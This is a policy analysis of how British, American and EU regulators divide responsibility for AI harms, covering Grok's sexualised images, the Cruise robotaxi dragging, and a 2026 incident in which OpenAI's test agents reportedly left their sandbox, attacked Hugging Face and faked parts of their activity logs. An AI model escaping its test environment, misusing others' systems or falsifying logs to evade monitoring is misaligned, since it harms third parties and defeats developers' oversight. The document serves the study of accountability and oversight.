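The UK government's 2023 white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, would work out what fairness requires of a lender's software. Regulators have no legal duty to follow the principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) warned that a regulator might ignore a principle that seemed to conflict with its statutory duties. Some regulators had already told the government that they might lack the legal basis to consider the principles.

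The white paper also planned a central function inside government to monitor risks, look for gaps and help regulators coordinate. This function belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on persuasion. In February 2024, ministers asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and many did. But the department cannot order the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to investigate a chatbot. Ministers can set online safety priorities that Ofcom, the communications regulator, must take into account, but Ofcom chooses its own cases. The department's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It needs the companies' agreement to get access, and it cannot block a release.

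The ICO, Ofcom, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which is voluntary. The forum publishes joint research and has run a pilot service advising businesses whose products concern several regulators, but it cannot settle a dispute between members or make a member take a case. Each member answers separately to Parliament and the courts, so nobody is accountable for a case that none of them takes. Two of the four regulators concerned with the hospital chatbot, the medicines regulator and the hospital inspectorate, do not belong to the forum.

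UK ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. As of December 2025, they had still not announced a timetable for an AI bill (Smakman, 2025, *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*). Parliament has instead dealt with AI through laws on other subjects, such as data protection and online safety.

Regulators can use these laws to change how companies handle data. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had secured such changes from ten developers. Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, also warned companies that use AI agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

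### How well British law protected three imaginary people

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, asked the law firm AWO to test the UK government's plan. AWO asked the same five questions about three people harmed by AI: a worker whose employer used it to manage shifts, a mortgage applicant whose lender used it to analyse biometric data such as face or voice measurements, and a benefits claimant who got advice from a government chatbot.

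| Question | Worker | Mortgage applicant | Benefits claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law make the organisation consider the risk beforehand? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator probably prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
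| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The number of regulators does not explain these results. The mortgage applicant had the best protection overall, although data protection law, equality law and the FCA's rules all applied. The benefits claimant depended on the ICO alone to prevent the harm. AWO expected more of the FCA than of the ICO because the FCA concentrates on one industry and has strong powers, and a free ombudsman can settle customers' complaints. The ICO has to cover the whole economy and takes a light approach to public bodies.

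These ratings are one firm's judgements about invented cases, and its client wanted stronger regulation. They do not measure how often regulators prevent harm. But they suggest that even the well-protected mortgage applicant would struggle to find out what the software had done, a problem that a clearer division of responsibility would not solve. The Ada Lovelace Institute also listed fields where no specialist regulator had clear overall responsibility for AI, including recruitment, policing and benefits administration.

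AWO assumed that a data protection bill then before Parliament would pass. The bill fell when the government called the 2024 election, but a 2025 act made a similar change, allowing organisations to make more kinds of important decision by computer alone if they tell people and let them contest the result. The right to contest therefore matters more now to people like the worker and the benefits claimant, who first have to suspect that something went wrong.

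AWO and the institute repeated the exercise in late 2025 with four AI assistants, used for emotional support, money management, legal claims and companionship. Smakman, of the institute, reported significant gaps in all four. Under British rules, for instance, an assistant is a medical device only if its intended purpose is medical. A developer that markets one for "wellbeing" will probably avoid the medicines regulator, even if seriously ill people come to rely on it. Data protection law entitles users to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an explanation of why the assistant gave a particular answer.

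### The sexualised images made by Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real adults and children. Grok had an account on Musk's social network X, where the images spread, and was also available as a separate service.

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on Monday 5 January, gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users, and opened a formal investigation the following Monday. The ICO first contacted X and xAI on 7 January, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). On 3 February, the ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into both companies.

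Ofcom was investigating whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images and removed them quickly. The ICO is investigating how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had safeguards against using people's data to make harmful images.

Ofcom also found a gap in its mandate, explaining on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. An image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the company must keep children from seeing it. Ofcom could therefore investigate the chatbot for making an illegal image in one place but not for making the same image in another.

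The ICO could partly fill this gap because its powers do not depend on whether anyone shares the image. But data protection law protects real people, and a sexual image Grok made of a child who did not exist might contain nobody's personal data. Possessing such an image is a crime, so the police could pursue the user, but that would not give a regulator responsibility for the tool.

The government knew that chatbots raised this kind of problem, and the technology secretary had told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that it would look at how to regulate them. In February 2026, after the images spread, ministers promised to extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

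By 15 January, X had said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images. This suggests that pressure can work before any penalty, although other governments and the public were also pressing the company. But *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reported a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

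Nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, and concentrated on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, but this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had corrected it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and ask a court to block a site. It must first publish a provisional decision and let the company respond. A rushed decision might not survive an appeal, but the people in the reported images have waited most of a year for a decision.

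### Who oversees AI in the United States

No US federal agency has general authority over AI. The table gives examples of the bodies that can act and those that can question them.

| Body | What it can do about AI | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Refuse to authorise software that counts as a medical device | Health secretary, Congress, federal courts |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Investigate vehicle defects and order recalls | Transportation secretary, Congress, federal courts |
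| Federal Trade Commission | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | Congress, federal courts and, increasingly, the president |
| Commerce Department | Restrict exports of advanced technology | The president and Congress, with little review by courts |
| State attorneys general | Sue companies under state law | Courts and, in most states, voters |
| State licensing bodies | Grant and suspend permits, such as those for robotaxis | Usually the governor, the legislature and state courts |

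The Federal Trade Commission was designed to be independent, but since February 2025 it has had to send its significant regulations to the White House for review. State attorneys general don't need federal approval to bring a case. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the state's AI act.

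If the man on warfarin had used a hospital chatbot in Ohio, the FDA could probably have treated it as a medical device, because the main exemption for software that supports medical decisions covers tools for professionals, not patients. The state attorney general might also have had a case if the developer had misled customers about the chatbot's safety. The FDA could deal with the product and the attorney general with the company's promises, but the man would have to know about both.

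### The dispute over state laws

AI companies and their supporters in Washington want federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. They argue that a developer cannot sensibly build a different model for each of the 50 states. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure in July.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so companies still have to obey state AI laws unless a court or Congress overrides them.

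Pre-emption would make responsibility clearer if Congress gave a federal agency the duties it took from the states. The House's measure would have suspended state laws without replacing them with comparable federal rules, so it would have removed overlaps but left gaps in oversight. Under state laws, however, a small state may be unable to afford the staff to investigate a large developer. As a compromise, Congress could set common federal duties and let state attorneys general enforce them. Companies would then have one set of rules, and residents of a state could still get help if the federal agency did nothing.

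### Federal control without an AI statute

The federal government can also control AI models without a new law. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, calls this a licensing system in practice.

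The department clearly had the power to act, but it is hard to hold accountable for how it used that power. The 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the government treats developers consistently.

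The White House has also obtained promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they must choose auditors before they know what standards will apply.

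These commitments come from a voluntary accord signed in September. A company that misses the deadline would embarrass itself but would not automatically break a law, though the Federal Trade Commission might argue that the broken public promise had deceived consumers. The White House task force answers to the president, and no statute requires it to tell Congress what the auditors find. An audit could help a regulator with the power to demand changes, but an audit alone does not provide the public explanation or the possible consequences that accountability requires.

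### The Cruise robotaxi collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Cruise had meant the taxi to clear the road after a minor crash, but not with a person underneath, so the system was unreliable.

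Four public bodies became involved. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationally, and the Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes.

| Body | What Cruise told it | When it acted | Penalty |
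|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | By the DMV's account, Cruise showed it a video on 3 October that ended when the taxi first stopped. It received the full video on 13 October | 24 October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| CPUC | Cruise reported the collision on 3 October but not the dragging. The CPUC received the full video on 19 October | Suspended permits on 24 October 2023, approved a settlement in June 2024 | $112,500 |
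| NHTSA | Cruise's early written reports left out the dragging | Opened an investigation in mid-October 2023, agreed a penalty in September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Justice Department | It examined what Cruise had told NHTSA | November 2024 | $500,000 |

Cruise disputed the DMV's account. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it. The employees had decided to rely on the video and did not mention the dragging. Even if this excuses what happened in the meeting, it does not excuse Cruise's incomplete written report. Cruise later admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise complied with a settlement.

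The DMV learned from another agency that the taxi had moved again, and then asked Cruise for the rest of the video. If no other agency had been involved, the DMV might have relied on the shorter account for much longer. The case supports Landau's argument that a second agency can catch what the first misses.

Overlap helped because one agency knew something the other did not, but the agencies did not share information reliably. The CPUC received the full video six days after the DMV, although both are California agencies.

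Three of the bodies penalised Cruise for leaving out the same fact, and their fines came to about $2.1 million. The DMV imposed no fine, but its suspension probably hurt Cruise more. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension is a strong argument for keeping state permits. NHTSA can order a recall, but California could take the taxis off its roads without first proving a nationwide defect.

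The agencies faced less public accountability. In August 2023, the CPUC voted to let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials, who had no power over the permits. The fire department had recorded dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in its way. The city's warnings were about blocked fire engines, so they do not prove that the commission should have foreseen that a robotaxi would drag a pedestrian. But no forum required the commission to explain afterwards whether it had given the city's evidence enough weight.

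### What two mapping studies found

Case histories cannot show how widespread the gaps are. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* looked for them in 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model scored how thoroughly each document covered 14 sectors and 24 risks. The researchers then compared these scores with a survey of 272 experts, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

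National security appeared in 61% of the documents, healthcare in 25% and finance in 14%. Yet the experts gave finance a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") for 17 of the 24 risks. Finance and healthcare had the largest mismatches when the researchers considered both how often documents mentioned a sector and in how much detail. Even for fraud, only a fifth of the relevant documents mentioned finance.

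The study also found that 261 of the 684 documents mentioned AI that fails to perform reliably, while 38 mentioned misaligned AI, which pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Only ten of the 38 described safeguards in detail. Nine documents mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, and one of these gave detailed measures.

A mismatch in the documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the collection leaves out most general laws. Finance and healthcare have many strict rules that never mention AI. The charge against Cruise, for example, came from a general law against falsifying records in federal investigations. The collection also includes proposals that never became law, and it gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. The researchers therefore treat the mismatches as places to investigate, not as proof that nobody is responsible.

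Schwab and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reading individual provisions and recording whether they were binding. Their study used data up to 30 July 2026 and covered four stages of control: assessing a model's risks, testing it, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They checked for missing provisions as carefully as for existing ones.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions for at least three of the four stages, but only 22% of provisions were in binding law. Eleven covered all four, but only five of those had more than one provision for each stage. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. About four in five of the public bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

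The bans that Schwab and colleagues found addressed what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. This difference matters in the Grok case because the British law that made it a crime, from 6 February 2026, to create an intimate image of someone without consent applies to the person who asks for the image. But whether a model can produce such images depends largely on the developer's training and safeguards.

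Neither study measured how often anyone used the rules it counted, so neither can show whether sectoral regimes work worse than an omnibus statute. A country with one well-staffed regulator and a broad old law could protect people better than a country with a provision for every stage.

### Applying the four tests

| Test | Grok images in Britain | Cruise in California | Withdrawal of Anthropic's models |
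|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Ofcom for images shared on X, no clear body for the separate service | The DMV for permission to drive, with three other bodies involved | Hard to predict that the export control authority would act |
| Power | Strong over X, partial over xAI | Strong | Strong |
| Timing | Investigation within a week, no decision after nine months | Permits suspended after 22 days | Hard to judge without knowing the danger |
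| Consequences | No penalty from Ofcom by October 2026 | Lost permits, fines and an admission | Little public explanation by the government |

The naming test could have exposed the British gap before anyone made the images. A lawyer applying it to the Online Safety Act in 2025 would have found that Ofcom was generally not responsible for a picture made privately by a chatbot. The central function was supposed to look for gaps, but regulators are not required to fill any it finds.

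California did better partly because the company's permit to operate depended on its continued good conduct. The DMV could act on a safety risk and a misleading account without waiting for the criminal case. Ofcom has to build a case against a service that needed no permit to open, as does the ICO with a chatbot. Requiring permits for every small AI product would be a heavy burden, but permits might suit a few dangerous uses where a regulator needs to stop a system quickly.

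The export control case shows that a sectoral system can also act quickly and forcefully against a developer. But the agency with the legal power to act may not be the one that knows most about the danger. For example, if a model were likely to give dangerous medical advice, an export authority could restrict foreign access to it without any special ability to judge the advice, while a medicines regulator with that ability might have no power over the model.

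## How authorities responded when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. American and European authorities had to decide whether the incident fell within their mandates, so it allows a rough comparison between divided American oversight and the EU AI Act.

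The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

| Authority | How it learned of the event | Legal power | What it did | Result by early December 2026 |
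|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Public statements | Receives reports of critical safety incidents | Told legislators on 10 August that the event fell below the reporting threshold | No report required |
| California attorney general | Public statements, then subpoenas | Can sue over unfair business practices and public nuisances | Announced an investigation by early September, sued on 16 November | Case pending |
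| Other state attorneys general | Public statements | Enforce state consumer and privacy laws | Wrote to OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August | No penalty announced |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | It has not said | Can investigate unfair or deceptive practices | Confirmed a wider investigation on 30 September | No findings announced |
| Federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and FBI | OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities | CISA helps defend networks, the FBI investigates crimes | Were coordinating with California by 10 August | No known public findings or charges |
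| EU AI Office | OpenAI told it | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, since 2 August | Sent requests for information, disclosed in October | No penalty announced |

### Why California's AI law did not require a report

California's law on advanced AI models, known as SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, even if the developer has not released them. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

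1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

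A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that did $900 million of damage but hurt nobody would not meet this definition. The definition mentions cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face attack was of this kind but much smaller.

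Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's homeland security division, told the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". He also acknowledged that the state had learned about it through voluntary disclosure, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow did not discuss the four definitions separately. The hearing's background paper left out the fourth, the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

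*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already considered all four. It ruled out the first three because the harm was too small. The fourth depended on three conditions. Public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations arguably did not apply, because the test measured hacking ability rather than deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet. If each condition had an independent 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 22%.

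Later in August, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This further evidence of deception helps to meet the first condition but does little to meet the third. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant "to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

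That aim is reasonable, because an office that received reports of every minor incident could miss the serious ones. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a government would already know about most disasters large enough to meet the threshold. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the gap exists in at least three states.

A mandatory report might also have contained little. SB 53 requires the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES must review developers' reports but need not pass them to the attorney general, who enforces the law. A report would also have come too late to reveal anything new. Even if OpenAI had discovered its role only on the day it went public, the deadline would have been 5 August.

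Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the event. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report some incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including cases in which a model acted without a user's request. But developers would have had to report such a case only if it increased the risk of a critical harm, so Wiener is probably too certain. A stronger argument for SB 1047 is that it would have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now says SB 53 should be stronger.

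### Why the attorney general used older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, so he did not need SB 53 to act. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law, which dates from 1872, lets officials ask a court to end a danger to the community.

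Neither law has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and both let a court order a company to change its conduct. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. It also forbids large developers from breaking their published safety frameworks or making misleading statements about them, so parts of it might have applied to OpenAI even though the reporting duty did not. But the developers write those frameworks, which concern catastrophic risks. The general laws let Bonta challenge OpenAI's testing without proving that it threatened a catastrophe.

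The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had left the environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

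Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a loss of control, how serious the cases were and how many tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

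According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that it was cooperating with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

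The independent report only partly supports OpenAI's claim of openness. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined 18 days of activity ending on 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did but could not judge whether managers should have stopped the tests earlier. State officials can use a subpoena to seek information on both questions.

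Other companies had similar incidents, as OpenAI says. Snow's testimony also mentioned Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic had already disclosed several cases. But the complaint concerns OpenAI's own conduct, alleging that it ignored warnings, misled the public and withheld information. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Smalley reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as restitution and an order to stop the practices. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, would owe $200,000 each. If it counted each of a million misled customers, they would owe $2.5 billion each. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a penalty at the low end of this range.

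The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a ruling that made former lead paint manufacturers pay for removing hazards from homes. But in 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against the opioid manufacturer Johnson & Johnson and objected to using nuisance law to regulate product sales. Bonta's claim may be easier to defend because it concerns a danger that OpenAI allegedly created through its own testing, not the sale of a lawful product.

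### Other states and the federal government

Other states acted before California did. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI. The next day, a group of attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

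The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September but would not comment further (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). The agency was reportedly preparing to request documents and testimony from executives (Slashdot, *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks*, 2026). The investigation came amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026).

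The FTC's investigation covers several companies and risks to consumers, so it isn't only a response to the Hugging Face attack. The attack also fits the FTC's mandate imperfectly, because the direct victim was another company and the main model involved was not on sale. The FTC would have a clearer case if OpenAI had misled its customers about safety.

Federal prosecutors face a different difficulty because they cannot charge an AI agent. The federal computer crime law generally requires a person to have gained access intentionally or knowingly, so prosecutors would need evidence about what OpenAI's employees knew or intended. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, said that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, the intrusion would probably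 have broken that law and led to an indictment or sanctions.

Snow told the hearing that California was coordinating directly with CISA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said the company was sharing lessons with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. Sharing lessons privately may help prevent another attack, but it does not hold anyone publicly accountable for the attack on Hugging Face.

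Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Around the same time, Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records with little success.

These authorities may ask OpenAI for similar documents, which takes up the company's time. But the overlap gives the public more than one chance of getting an answer. If OpenAI withheld records from California, as Bonta alleges, Alabama or the FTC might still obtain them. In the Cruise robotaxi case, one agency asked for the full video only after another told it that the taxi had moved again.

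### What OpenAI told the AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. "Serious harm to property" can be enough to count as a serious incident, even without 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident were vague or undefined, so a company might dispute whether a break-in at Hugging Face qualified.

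The AI Office heard about three incidents in different ways:

- OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, as Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, reported with his co-author Hannes Bastians.
- OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.
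- The European Commission said it had received no formal report about a separate incident at RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language.

The missing RubyGems report does not prove that anyone broke the law. The incident may not have met the definition, the company may have believed that Article 55 did not apply, or it may have told the Commission informally. The wiki report also does not prove that OpenAI was required to file it, since a company may report as a precaution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

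The wiki incident happened in May but became public only in early September. Outside researchers discovered it, not OpenAI or the AI Office. A legal duty to report does not help with an incident that the company hasn't noticed.

The AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the requests became public in October. When the Commission makes such a request formally under the Act, it can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. This gives the AI Office some of the leverage of an American subpoena. But a request is only the start of an investigation and doesn't imply that the company broke a rule.

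### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's reporting duty applies to a model that the developer is still testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web points out that Article 55's duties start at that point. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released.

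Herbosch and Bastians nevertheless concluded that the incident was reportable, but warned that future incidents might not be. One possible reason for the distinction is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The Assembly's background paper indicates that OpenAI had already released one of the two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU, OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. An attack by unreleased models alone would have no such link to the European market.

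There is also a case for a broader interpretation. The Act calls for developers to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, and Commission guidance treats that life as beginning with the main training run. On this view, a developer cannot ignore a dangerous incident just because it happened before launch. But the narrower interpretation is easier to defend from the text because the exclusion explicitly mentions testing. The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

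The dispute matters because a developer's most capable models are usually those it has not yet released. Arnold and Llerena note that companies may also run these models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in this test. A report required only after launch could come too late to protect companies like Hugging Face. But a rule that covered every experiment would burden researchers and send the AI Office many reports of minor failures. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering unreleased models only when they affect someone outside the company.

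California's SB 53 clearly covers unreleased models but usually requires companies to report only extreme harm. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm but may exclude unreleased models. California could lower its threshold, and the EU could extend its reporting duty to unreleased models, without either changing how it divides work among agencies.

### The four tests

The EU had made it clearer than the US which authority was responsible. Before July, a lawyer could have identified the AI Office as the body responsible for a powerful general-purpose model, though not with certainty if the model was unreleased. In California, the lawyer would have found that Cal OES received reports of critical safety incidents, but that an attack like this one probably didn't count as one. The lawyer would have struggled to predict whether the state attorney general, another state or the FTC would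 take the case.

Cal OES had little power because SB 53 let it receive reports but not investigate. Bonta could issue subpoenas and sue. The AI Office has strong powers over developers, but it could not use them until 2 August. OpenAI's reporting duty already applied in July, so Europe had a rule that its regulator could not yet enforce.

No authority acted in time to prevent the attack. OpenAI had seen irregular activity weeks earlier, but there is no sign that any regulator knew about it. After OpenAI admitted its role, the first group of states responded within two weeks, and California sued after 118 days. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI for an explanation became public in October, but it may have made the first one earlier.

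Neither system had fully passed the consequences test by early December. Bonta's lawsuit could lead to penalties and a court order, and the AI Office could still fine OpenAI if it found a breach. Cal OES did have to give an account to a forum when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether the SB 53 thresholds gave the state enough information. He said the office was still evaluating them, which didn't settle whether the law would change.

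### What one event can show

The Hugging Face case shows that a law written for AI can fail to cover an AI incident and that an older general law can partly fill the gap. This counts against the claim that governments always need an AI statute before they can act. But SB 53's failure is weak evidence against having one AI law for all sectors, because SB 53 is a narrow law about the most powerful models and a lower reporting threshold would have changed the result.

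Timing makes the European response even harder to judge. California's attorney general used laws that his office has enforced for decades. The AI Office gained its main powers three weeks after the attack and had only a small evaluation team. If it moved slowly, the cause could be inexperience or the structure of the AI Act. The wiki incident is a somewhat better test because it became public after the AI Office had its powers, though it happened earlier, in May.

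A fairer comparison would use an incident that began well after August 2026 and affected organisations in both places. It would measure how soon each regulator learned of the incident, whether it could get the company's records and whether it could stop a dangerous test. Even then, one fast investigation might be due more to a determined official than to a good system.

Publicity also affected the response. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it, so state attorneys general could pursue a famous case without finding it themselves. Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, adjusted for public credit, predicts that many agencies will pursue famous cases and neglect obscure ones. The response fits that prediction, but officials may also have acted because the attack was serious. The 80 alleged losses of control would provide a better test than this single well-known attack. If OpenAI has to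 disclose them in court, researchers could check which incidents SB 53 and the AI Act required it to report, which it did report, and whether any authority investigated before the press found out.

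## Ways to assign responsibility before harm occurs

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American authorities had to work out afterwards which of them was responsible for the case. Legislators could settle much of this in advance, but different measures solve different problems. Naming a responsible agency helps only if warnings reach it and it has the power to stop the system.

### A lead agency with a default duty

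Jordan River Anderson, a Cree boy from Manitoba, was born in 1999 with complex medical needs. When he was two, his doctors agreed that he could leave hospital for a specialised home. The federal and provincial governments argued about who should pay for his care there, and he died in hospital at age five. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons endorsed "Jordan's Principle", under which the government that a First Nations child's family approaches first must pay for the service and can recover the money from the other government later.

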